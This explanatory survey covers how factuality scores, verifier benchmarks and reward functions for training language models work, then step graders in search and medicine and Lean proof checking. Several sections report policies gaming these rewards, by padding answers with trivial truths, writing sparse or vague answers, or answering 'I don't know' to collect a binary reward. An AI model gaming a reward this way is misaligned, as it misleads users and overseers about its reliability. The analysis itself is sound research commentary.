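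An author can raise a factuality score without correcting anything. Suppose a biography contains ten claims and the sources support seven, for a score of 0.70. If the author adds ten trivial truths, such as that the subject was a person, had parents and lived on Earth, the sources support 17 of 20 claims. The score rises to 0.85, though the three unsupported claims are still there. Deleting everything except one supported claim would raise it to 1.

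Wei and colleagues addressed the second trick by also rewarding length. Their measure combines precision, the share of claims supported, with a kind of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. The combined score is

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a target of 20 claims, the three versions of the biography compare as follows.

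| Version | Supported claims | Share supported | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| With ten trivial truths | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One safe claim | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The formula lowers the scores of very short answers, but it increases the reward for padding, since trivial true claims now raise both precision and recall. SAFE's relevance check would not necessarily remove these claims, because they are about the right person. VeriScore uses a version of the same formula, and a trivial claim such as "she had parents" is verifiable, so it could count there too.

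Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that obvious or repeated claims could inflate scores like FActScore, and proposed a filter in *Core* (2024). Before scoring, *Core* selects claims that do not repeat one another, favouring informative ones. If it removed all ten trivial truths, the padded biography's score would return to 0.70. But somebody must define "informative". A person's birth in Warsaw is obvious to some readers and new to others, and a strict filter could remove plain facts that the reader needed. OpenAI's labellers faced a similar choice when they separated steps that made progress from steps that were merely correct.

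### Errors in the tests themselves

Researchers choose among fact verifiers by comparing them on benchmarks, which inherit all of these decisions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 items from 14 such benchmarks. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and the verifier must decide whether the document supports the statement.

Four large language models judged every item. Where at least one of them disagreed with the official label, three further model judges examined its reasoning. If all three approved, two of the authors reviewed the item. They reviewed 344 items and at first agreed on only 52%. After a second round, they classed 117 items as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as mistakes by the models. Mislabelled items made up 6.7% of the whole collection and ambiguous ones 9.1%.

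One ambiguous item requires deciding whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football team. Both are names for Manchester United, but the document doesn't explain this, so the answer depends on how much outside knowledge the reader is allowed to use. FEVER's researchers had worried about a nearly identical case, the claim that "David Beckham was with United".

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of nine verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth, even though its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second as its score rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Newer models have since superseded these, but the result still matters for anyone choosing a verifier, because faults in about one item in six were enough to reorder models whose scores had been close.

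The design of the audit favours large models to some extent. People reviewed a label only if a large model had disagreed with it, so any wrong label that all four models accepted stayed in place. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but o1 and the others that rose probably judge some claims the same way. MiniCheck's fall may therefore be exaggerated, though this doesn't make the corrections wrong, since two people had to agree on each one.

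Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the 16% figure to the original benchmarks. Before the audit, they used a language model to discard statements that seemed unverifiable or ambiguous out of context, which removed about 42% of the examples, so the original datasets may well contain a larger share of doubtful items.

On the ambiguous items, o1 scored 9.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmarks resolve ambiguous cases differently, so no consistent reading would match all the labels. The selection of items must also have affected these scores, because an item entered this group only if a large model had disagreed with its label. In either case, a high score on these items would mainly show that a verifier had learned particular annotators' habits.

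Developers often clean fact-checking datasets before training on them. He et al. gave GPT-4o the claims and evidence from two datasets descended from FEVER, and kept only the examples, about 70%, for which its verdict and choice of evidence both matched the official ones. This filter removes mislabelled claims, but also claims that GPT-4o got wrong or reasonably read another way. The remaining labels still come from human annotators, but they were kept only if they matched GPT-4o's answers.

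## Training language models on factuality scores

Claim-by-claim scores were first used to test models, but in 2025 several teams used them as training rewards. Reinforcement learning had made models better at mathematics and code, yet *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that it also made them hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, more often. A biography or an explanation has no answer key to train against, so the nearest substitute was the share of its claims that a search could support.

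### Why the share of supported claims is a poor reward

Suppose a model could write twenty claims about a person, ten with a 95% chance of being right and ten with a 60% chance. If it writes all twenty, about 78% will be right on average. If it writes only the safer ten, the share rises to 95%, but the reader loses about six true claims. Vagueness also raises the share, since "in the nineteenth century" is more likely to be right than an exact date.

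In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a study from Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to imitate the most accurate of its own answers. The share of claims that were supported rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When they trained on pairs of better and worse answers instead, they had to pick pairs of similar length so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write less.

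Another problem is that rewarding the number of claims as well can lead a model to pad its answers with correct facts that don't address the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

The Meta team's reward therefore has three terms:

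R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that VeriScore, the claim-by-claim scorer, marks as supported. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

VeriScore also measures detail, so an answer counts as detailed if it has many supported claims. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the team was training, judges relevance. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether the answer from the model in training is better. It is instructed not to check any facts.

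The team tried several weights. The last column of the table shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, a stronger judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Share only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
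| Share and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weighted ten times more | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

Rewarding only the share of supported claims surprisingly did not lead to sparse answers, perhaps partly because of the "+ 1" in the formula. The team added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives one correct claim out of one a score of 0.5 and fifty out of fifty a score of 0.98. However, the answers became less relevant. Rewarding detail as well made them more accurate and more detailed by VeriScore's count, but the judge rated them even lower because the policy had added general truths that had little to do with the question.

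The main model in the study uses share and relevance, with the weight on detail set to 0. Its answers still contain 23% more supported claims than the original model's, and half as many unsupported ones. The drop in unsupported claims is a clear improvement. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left out this and most of the other invented claims, and added the hospital's correct address. It also wrote that the hospital "offers a broad spectrum of medical specialties", a safe kind of statement that scores well but is of little use to most readers.

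The relevance term is a fairly weak defence against such filler. In the earlier padding example, adding ten trivial truths to the biography raised its count of supported claims from 7 out of 10 to 17 out of 20. The first term of this reward would then rise from 7/11 (0.64) to 17/21 (0.81). The relevance bonus is only 0.1, so the padded version would win even if the judge preferred the original. The bonus can decide between answers of similar accuracy, which may be enough in practice, since the training method compares answers to the same question. No human readers checked the results, because the team found this too expensive.

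### A single contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a study led from the University of Washington, dropped the counting altogether. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward gives a whole answer 1 or 0. It works as follows:

1. The researchers took real users' prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and had GPT-4.1 select those that called for facts.
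2. For each prompt, they searched Google using the reply already in the dataset and stored up to ten web pages. They discarded prompts with fewer than three.
3. During training, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt. For each one, a keyword-matching method called BM25 picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the passages and the whole answer, and looks for contradictions. If it finds one, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is 1.

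The researchers describe this rule in two incompatible ways. They write that an answer counts as correct if evidence supports all the information in it, but they instruct the verifier to give full marks to an answer containing information that isn't in the documents, as long as the documents don't contradict it. They trained the policy using the verifier's instructions, so a claim passes if the verifier finds no contradiction.

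The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of rare subjects. AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, is one of the ten general tests, which also cover mathematics, code and knowledge.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
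| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating its most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Pairs of more and less factual answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward from a general quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced false statements the most and left general skills roughly unchanged. VeriScore reduced them almost as much in long answers but sharply lowered the model's score on open-ended instructions. The researchers attribute this drop to VeriScore's continuous score, which a model can raise by stating trivial or irrelevant truths.

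That comparison is somewhat unfair to VeriScore. The researchers' description of the VeriScore reward mentions no relevance term, and the Meta team had also found that judges disliked the answers when relevance was missing. The VeriScore run also stopped after 1,000 training steps, half the usual number, to limit the damage to general skills. The researchers stopped training whenever any general test fell by more than 10%, so general skills were preserved partly because of when training stopped.

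### A true claim that no source mentions

Suppose a biography of an architect makes nine claims that the stored pages support, and adds that she learned the cello as a child. The cello claim is true, but none of the pages mention it.

If the reward is the share of supported claims, the biography scores 9/10. It would score 9/9 without the cello claim, so training teaches the policy to leave that claim out. Under the binary rule, the biography scores 1 with or without it. Both rewards would be the same if the architect had never played the cello and the pages didn't mention that either, so neither rule can distinguish a true claim from an invented one when the sources don't address it. Requiring support puts the burden of proof on the policy, just as the fact-checkers expect a speaker to back up a claim, while looking for contradictions puts it on the verifier.

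The better rule depends on how much the sources cover. Detailed pages about a famous person would contradict many invented claims, so the lack of a contradiction is some evidence that a claim is harmless. Almost any claim about an obscure person could pass. The researchers made this problem worse by searching with a single reply, since the results probably cover what that reply discussed better than what it left out. A policy could in principle learn to make up claims about topics the pages don't cover.

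There is good evidence that the model mostly didn't move its made-up claims to topics without sources. The researchers trained it with the lenient rule but tested its long answers with the strict one, which counted a claim as correct only if retrieved text supported it. If the model had moved its made-up claims that way, the share of unsupported claims would not have fallen so far.

In a further experiment, Chen, Asai and colleagues split answers into claims and rewarded the share that nothing contradicted. The policy again wrote correct statements of little relevance, so leniency does not explain why the all-or-nothing reward prevented padding either. Padding gains nothing under an all-or-nothing reward, because another true claim cannot raise a score of 1 or 0.

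### Fewer claims and more refusals

Before training with the binary reward, Qwen3-8B made an average of 30.0 claims per biography, of which 8.8 were correct. Afterwards it made 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. It dropped about 16 false or unsupported claims per biography and almost no correct ones. This is an improvement for nearly any reader, and AlpacaEval's judge rated the shorter answers about as highly as the old ones.

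The effect on short questions is more mixed. PopQA asks for simple facts about well-known and obscure subjects, and the researchers allowed the model to answer "I don't know". Per 1,000 questions, the changes were roughly these:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 204 | 712 | 84 |
| After | 180 | 268 | 552 |

After training, the policy gave about 24 fewer correct answers and 444 fewer wrong ones. When the researchers told it to guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so it hadn't lost any knowledge. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the user. Someone checking a medicine would gladly accept it, but someone trying to remember the name of a film might prefer a guess.

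"I don't know" earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, because it contradicts nothing. Suppose that seven of the policy's eight answers to a hard question are detailed but each contain an error, so they earn 0, and the eighth admits to knowing very little. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65. The reward doesn't discourage the policy from giving that answer to easy questions too.

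A separate part of the training objective, the KL penalty, discourages very short, uninformative answers. It grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from the original model's. When the researchers set the penalty too low, the policy wrote such answers, which earned the reward but did worse on AlpacaEval. The policy had adapted to the verifier in a way that didn't benefit anyone asking a question. The amount of detail in the final model's answers therefore depends a good deal on the original model's habits and the penalty strength the researchers chose.

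A policy can also try to avoid penalties by hedging, but whether this works depends on the scorer's instructions. For the VeriScore reward, the researchers instructed the claim extractor to ignore phrases such as "may be" and extract the underlying factual association if people commonly report it. A policy that writes that a drug "may cause" headaches could then be marked down as if it had written "causes". This prevents empty hedging, but it also removes the reward for expressing genuine uncertainty.

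### What the base model already knows

Both rewards so far depend on web pages chosen for the question. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Baidu instead based the reward on what the model could already say correctly before this training. They sampled eight answers per question from the base model, split them into claims, and had a larger model check each claim against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. They then removed duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims, leaving a checklist of about eleven facts per question.

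The policy is rewarded for covering more of the checklist and for getting checklist facts right when it mentions them. It also earns reward from a small "truthfulness" model, trained on the supported and refuted claims, that estimates whether each claim in the answer is true. The policy can therefore train without any searches. The researchers also penalised excessive length and added a small reward for general quality.

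This reward has yet another way of handling claims the source doesn't settle. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia supported about 552,000 of the base model's claims, refuted 26,000 and failed to settle 115,000. The researchers left the unsettled claims out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data. If Wikipedia doesn't mention the architect's cello, the policy earns no checklist credit for mentioning it. The claim still gets a truthfulness score, but with no document to support it, the score is a guess based on how similar claims fared and could be high or low.

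The separate parts of the reward had opposite effects. Li and colleagues measured precision and recall, the two parts of F1@K, on questions drawn from Wikipedia, with a target of 32 supported claims.

| Reward for the 14-billion model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 |
| FActScore, the share of supported claims | 0.473 | 0.532 |

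Training on truthfulness alone produced the most accurate answers, but GPT-4.1 chose the original model's answers over them in most comparisons. The checklist restored the detail those answers had lost. Li and colleagues write that FActScore rewards consistently raise precision but lower recall. That happened here, but the same reward slightly raised recall on two other benchmarks.

Readers benefit when the model covers more of the facts it already knew, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy learns nothing new. If the base model never mentioned an important fact in its eight answers, that fact is not on the checklist, and an answer without it can still earn full marks for coverage. Checking against Wikipedia removes many of the base model's errors, but someone still has to decide which true claims are important enough to keep. On average, about 27 of every 38 true claims were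 left off the checklist.

### The rewards compared again in 2026

In *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft trained five small models with both the binary reward and the VeriScore reward, this time including the terms for detail and relevance. They tested the models on five sets of questions.

| Model | Measure | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
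|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Precision | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Precision | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

The two rewards had nearly the same effect, with combined scores differing by less than one point for each of the five models. Neither had much effect on Qwen3-8B, and both increased the number of supported claims in Llama-3.1-8B's answers without making the answers more accurate.

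This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 results. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues had used the binary reward to cut Qwen3-8B's unsupported claims from 76% to 46%, whereas in Luo and colleagues' test the supported share went from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two studies used different models to check the claims, which could explain why their scores differ but is unlikely to explain why only one found an improvement. Luo and colleagues were also proposing a rival method, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The benefit of the binary reward probably depends on training details that nobody has yet isolated.

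Their own method uses factuality scores to prepare training examples rather than as rewards. VeriScore checks each sentence of a model's reasoning, and the sentence is labelled "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to use only reliable sentences, and the model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer. The best threshold was about 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.4, a sentence with two supported claims out of five counts as reliable, and GPT-5 is instructed to treat it as fully correct. A true sentence without a source would be labelled unreliable, and GPT-5 would soften it or leave it out.

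For the 14-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 62.7 to 72.5 and recall fell only from 79.9 to 78.8, although the answers were 61% shorter. Much of the missing text was probably filler or error. But recall stops rising once an answer reaches a target number of supported claims, which Luo and colleagues set at the median across all the models' answers. If the original model often exceeded that target, the new one could have dropped many true claims without lowering its recall.

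In another experiment, training Qwen3-8B to decline when it was likely to be wrong lowered its combined score from 65.6 to 30.2, because a refusal contains no supported claims and so scores 0 on this test. The same refusal would have earned 1 under the binary reward.

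## Step graders that look up evidence in medicine and search

A model that researches a question makes many searches and inferences before it answers, and a reward for the final answer doesn't show which of them went wrong. A grader can score each one separately. But a search query is neither true nor false, so the grader can't check it against a document and has to judge whether it is relevant to the question.

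In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) built such a grader for questions that take several searches to answer. Their policy model writes out its reasoning, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, reads the top three results, and repeats this until it answers. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each of 2,000 questions. A second model, QwQ-32B, labelled all 109,664 steps good or bad, with reasons. A step counted as bad unless it made a verifiable contribution.

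| Step | Share of steps | Good if it | Bad if it | Labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 71.2% | is specific, finds relevant documents or tries something new after a failure | is vague, repeats a failed search or finds irrelevant documents | 71.4% |
| Answer | 28.3% | is specific and follows from the documents | lacks support or comes without a successful search | 46.5% |
| Reasoning alone | 0.5% | extracts useful information or identifies a gap | restates earlier text or adds unsupported claims | 26.3% |

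Under these rules, a policy gets a bad label if it answers correctly from memory or relies on a fact that became true after 2018.

Kim and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the whole attempt and the correct answer, so it labelled the steps with hindsight. They then trained a smaller grader to reproduce its labels and reasons. The smaller grader's prompt includes the current query but not its results or the correct answer, so the grader has to predict whether a search will help. They also kept the labels for steps after the first mistake, because a policy can recover from a bad search with a better one.

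### From step grades to a policy

For each of 5,000 questions, a program built a tree of attempts with up to three alternatives for each next step. It valued a step by

V = Q + 0.3 × r

where r is the grader's verdict (1 or 0) and Q is a running average that depends mainly on how well the answers reached from that step match the answer key. The program then paired alternatives that started from the same point, and training made the policy more likely to write the higher-valued one. Suppose two searches have Q values of 0.7 and 0.6. If the grader rejects the first and accepts the second, their values become 0.7 and 0.9, and training favours the second. The grade can't reverse a gap in Q of more than 0.3.

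Kim and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred side's answer scored at least 0.2 out of 1 against the answer key and the two sides' scores differed by at least 0.2. This left 15,877 pairs. They criticise earlier methods for scoring steps by the final answer, but their own pairs also depend heavily on it.

The trained policy gave exactly the expected answer to 34.5% of questions, averaged over five test sets. The average was 32.7% when the pairs were built without the grader, and 32.0% for Search-R1, an earlier system that learned from final answers alone but used about 170,000 training questions. The grader's contribution is less certain than these averages suggest. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the average fell to 31.4%, below the result with no grader, and with a weight of 1 it was 33.4%. Chance differences between training runs may be about as large as the gain.

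The grader also reduced the share of correct answers that followed at least one bad step, from 40.3% to 26.8%. QwQ-32B judged which steps were bad here too, so the drop is good evidence that the policy learned QwQ-32B's standard, but not that the standard is right.

The grader's written criticism was harder to use. When the researchers had a model rewrite failed attempts in response to it and added the rewrites to the training data, the average fell to 23.8%. The rewritten steps discussed the criticism, which the policy never receives in normal use.

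### Measuring agreement on the labels

Kim and colleagues audited QwQ-32B's labels in two ways. They labelled 50 attempts themselves, and agreed with it on 84% of steps. They also had Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, label 500 steps using the same rubric. The published totals imply this division of the 499 steps with valid labels:

| | Claude: good | Claude: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B: good | 216 | 58 | 274 |
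| QwQ-32B: bad | 39 | 186 | 225 |
| Total | 255 | 244 | 499 |

The models agreed on 402 steps, or 80.6%, but two labellers who ignored the steps entirely would also agree on some. QwQ-32B called 54.9% of the steps good and Claude 51.1%. If their labels were unrelated, both would say "good" on 28.1% of steps (0.549 × 0.511) and "bad" on 22.0%, which makes 50.1% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the labellers filled:

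kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.806 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.61

Kappa varied greatly by type of step.

| Step | Number audited | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The models agreed on 28 of 50 reasoning steps, when chance would have produced about 25 agreements. Kim and colleagues reply that whether a thought adds useful information is inherently subjective, and that reasoning steps were only 10% of the audit. They could have made this reply stronger, since such steps are just 0.5% of the training data. But searches are 71% of that data, and the models disagreed on nearly a quarter of the audited searches. Relevance is therefore a weakness in the labels even without the reasoning steps.

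### Grading medical reasoning against documents

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained a grader that reads medical texts alongside the reasoning it grades. A retrieval program searches clinical guidelines, a reference work for clinicians, textbooks and a collection on rare diseases, then passes on as many of the 32 top-ranked documents as fit in a fixed space. To create the training labels, Gemini 2.0 Flash read these documents, an exam question, its correct answer and a solution, then labelled each step of the solution 0 or 1. The labels cost about $20 in total. The grader, a model with 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce them without seeing the correct answer.

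In one example, a pregnant patient has too much amniotic fluid. The fifth step of a solution attributes this to a blockage in the fetus's urinary tract, but according to a retrieved document, such a blockage causes too little fluid. Med-PRM gave the first four steps high scores and the fifth a much lower one. A grader without access to documents gave the fifth step a fairly high score.

To test Med-PRM, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write 64 solutions to each question in seven medical test sets. The most common answer was right 70.0% of the time on average. Weighting each vote by Med-PRM's score raised this to 72.7%, compared with 71.0% for a grader trained on soft labels from continuations.

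Gemini's labels were also closer to expert judgment. On hard questions, their correlation with expert labels was 0.71, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 for labels computed from continuations. Two senior medical students wrote the expert labels, and a physician reviewed them. These labels covered 180 steps from only six questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Med-PRM did less well in an outside test. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical reasoning and had physicians review the results. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the bad steps but rejected so many sound ones that its overall score was 56.1 out of 100, against 75.4 for GPT-5.4. This score may understate its ability, because Med-PRM was trained to grade using documents, while graders in the benchmark judge steps from the question and the reasoning.

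Omissions, such as a missed safety check, are hard to find by looking things up because there is no statement for a document to contradict. Even a grader that Zheng and colleagues trained on their own data, and that used no documents, caught only 69% of missed safety checks and 53% of missing prerequisites.

### Conflicting, outdated and missing guidance

Med-PRM's labelling instructions contain no rule for guidelines that conflict or have been replaced. The exam's answer settled such cases, because Gemini had to give 0 to any explanation that didn't match it. If two current guidelines recommended different drugs and the exam accepted only one, a step that followed the other guideline would get 0, however well documented it was. If the recommendation had changed since the exam, the label would still follow the old one.

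The choice of documents also favours the expected answer. During training, the retrieval query included a correct solution, which probably brought up texts that agreed with it. In use, the query includes a randomly chosen solution, which may be wrong.

The instructions are ambiguous when the retrieved documents don't address a step. They assign a score of 0 to reasoning "not based on medical evidence" but don't specify whether that evidence has to be in the retrieved documents.

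Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and their fact-checking system, OpenFC, on 750 health claims that medical experts had judged from systematic reviews and clinical trials. GPT-5.4 recognised 60% of the claims with insufficient evidence when it answered from memory, but only 46% when it could search the web. OpenFC, which always searches, recognised 40%. With search, the models may have treated related pages as sufficient evidence. Some of the pages may also have contained good evidence that the experts' sources lacked.

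Conflicting evidence was even harder to recognise. On a set of climate claims, OpenFC recognised 12% of those with evidence on both sides, and GPT-5.4 with search recognised 1%. OpenFC recognised 68% on numerical claims from a dataset it had trained on, so models can learn to report conflicts, but this skill did not transfer well to the climate claims. All these tests concern verdicts on whole claims. Neither *Med-PRM* nor *MedPRMBench* reports a test of step grading with conflicting or superseded guidelines, so how well step grading handles them is an open question.

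Physicians also disagree about individual steps. When two physicians independently labelled the same 5,763 steps for *MedPRMBench*, their kappa was 0.69. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they excluded 1,600 cases that failed this vote. The models could therefore overrule a doctor, and the excluded cases probably include some on which doctors would reasonably differ. The team published the original annotations, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

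Some medical guidelines are precise enough for a program to apply. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (2026) uses fixed rules to check each step in assessing whether a clinical study's design could have biased its results. This removes the grader's discretion, but someone still has to choose the guideline and update the program when the guideline changes.

### Rewarding the expected evidence

Veri-R1, the fact-checking method by He and colleagues, avoids a separate judgment of relevance by comparing the policy's evidence with passages that annotators had selected. Its reward is

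R = 2 × w × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + overlap + format

The overlap is the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either. Format is 1 if the output follows the rules. The weight w is 1 if the policy cites all the annotated passages, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the annotators selected passages A and B, but a third passage, C, would settle the claim by itself.

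| Verdict | Passages cited | Verdict reward | Overlap | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Right | A, B and C | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Right | C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The policy earns more reward for reaching a wrong verdict with the expected passages than for reaching the right verdict with an unexpected one. Unexpected passages are common enough to matter, because much of the evidence that FEVER's annotators missed was redundant, and any redundant passage can lead to the same verdict.

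The half credit limits this penalty only for claims with at least three annotated passages, since one out of two is not more than half. He and colleagues also set w to 1 whenever the correct verdict is "not enough information", because the annotated evidence for such claims is often partial or missing. Neither measure gives credit for a complete alternative.

The strictness does serve a purpose. Without the weight, one policy began taking shortcuts after about 60 training steps and cited all the annotated evidence much less often. With the full reward, a small Qwen model got both the verdict and the evidence right on 49% of FEVER claims, up from 19%. Its accuracy on the verdict alone rose only from 63% to 70%, so much of the improvement came from choosing the same passages as the annotators.

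### Rewarding economical searches

OpenFC's reward doesn't depend on which pages the policy uses. A right verdict earns 1, correct formatting earns 0.05, and economical searching earns up to 0.15. The economy bonus is multiplied by

2^(−⌊(t − t_min) / 2⌋), capped at 1

where t is the number of searches and page visits, and t_min is the lowest such number among correct attempts at the same claim that used more than three. The brackets mean rounding down. If t_min is 4, an attempt with four or five calls earns the full 0.15, one with six earns 0.075, and one with eight earns about 0.04. Attempts with three calls or fewer earn no bonus.

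This penalises good searches for being too short or too long. A policy that finds the decisive official record in two calls gets no bonus, and one that keeps looking for contrary evidence after finding support gets a smaller bonus. Wang and colleagues set the minimum to discourage hasty verdicts. They limit the penalty for long searches by adjusting the target to each claim, tolerating one extra call, and keeping the bonus small enough that a wrong verdict can never score higher than a right one.

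The small bonus can still have a large effect because OpenFC trains with a version of GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at a claim are correct and well formatted, but seven use four calls and one uses eight. The longer attempt scores about 1.09 instead of 1.20, which gives it an advantage of −2.65 before any weighting by claim type, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. The researchers partly avoid this by training only on claims that the policy had failed at least once in three tries, but groups in which every answer is correct become more common as the policy improves.

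Before this stage, OpenFC is trained on example searches in which GPT-5.1 reviewed each step after the first and could revise it before it took effect. GPT-5.1 wasn't given the correct verdict, so it couldn't favour steps just because they led to it. But it was given only the claim, the previous step with its result, and the proposed step, so a sound inference from a page found several searches earlier could look unsupported. The researchers then kept only examples with a correct verdict and more than three calls, which excluded the short route before the bonus applied.

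Adding the economy bonus to ordinary GRPO also changed how the policy searched. The policy opened 0.6 pages per claim, down from about two, and ran more searches. It relied more on the short extracts in search results, which can omit a qualification on the page. In the full method, which also gives extra weight to claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, the policy opened 2.35 pages per claim and was more accurate.

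## Formal proof checkers: Lean and the AI proofs of 2026

In mathematics, a proof checker is a stricter verifier than a document search. It is a program that accepts an inference only if it follows by fixed rules of logic from what the program has already accepted. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and formalising that proof (translating it into code that a checker can read) took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 AI models began to do such work in days. Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and its models generated the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

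### What the kernel checks

Lean, introduced by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura in 2013, is the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. Its users rarely write out every inference. Instead, they write short commands called tactics, which Lean expands into a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each inference. For 2 + 2 = 4, according to the university notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, the single command "decide" expands into a very short proof that leaves the kernel to carry out the calculation. Users don't have to trust the tactics, because the kernel should reject any bad inference that a buggy tactic produces.

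This settles several questions that divided the human graders. In an expanded Lean proof nothing is left out, and it makes no difference how hard a step is to follow. But people still have to settle four other matters:

1. The statement. Somebody has to decide whether the formula given to Lean means the same as the theorem in words.
2. The definitions. The formula may mention a group or the zeta function, and somebody has to define these in code.
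3. The axioms. Most Lean mathematics rests on three standard assumptions, but a file can add more, including the very theorem it is supposed to prove. The keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, also works as an assumption. A command that lists a theorem's axioms exposes both.
4. The build. The code has to compile in full, with known versions of Lean and its library.

Most projects take their definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, where over 700 contributors have assembled more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

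### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Excluding that case wouldn't fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ too. The statement has to require that a, b and c are all positive.

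Lean compiles the false version without warning, since a false statement can be well formed, but it won't compile a proof of it. People therefore usually discover this kind of mistake when they try to prove the theorem and can't. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the code had restricted n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but Fermat could prove that result himself.

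### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with formal checking working, although three papers are not much evidence.

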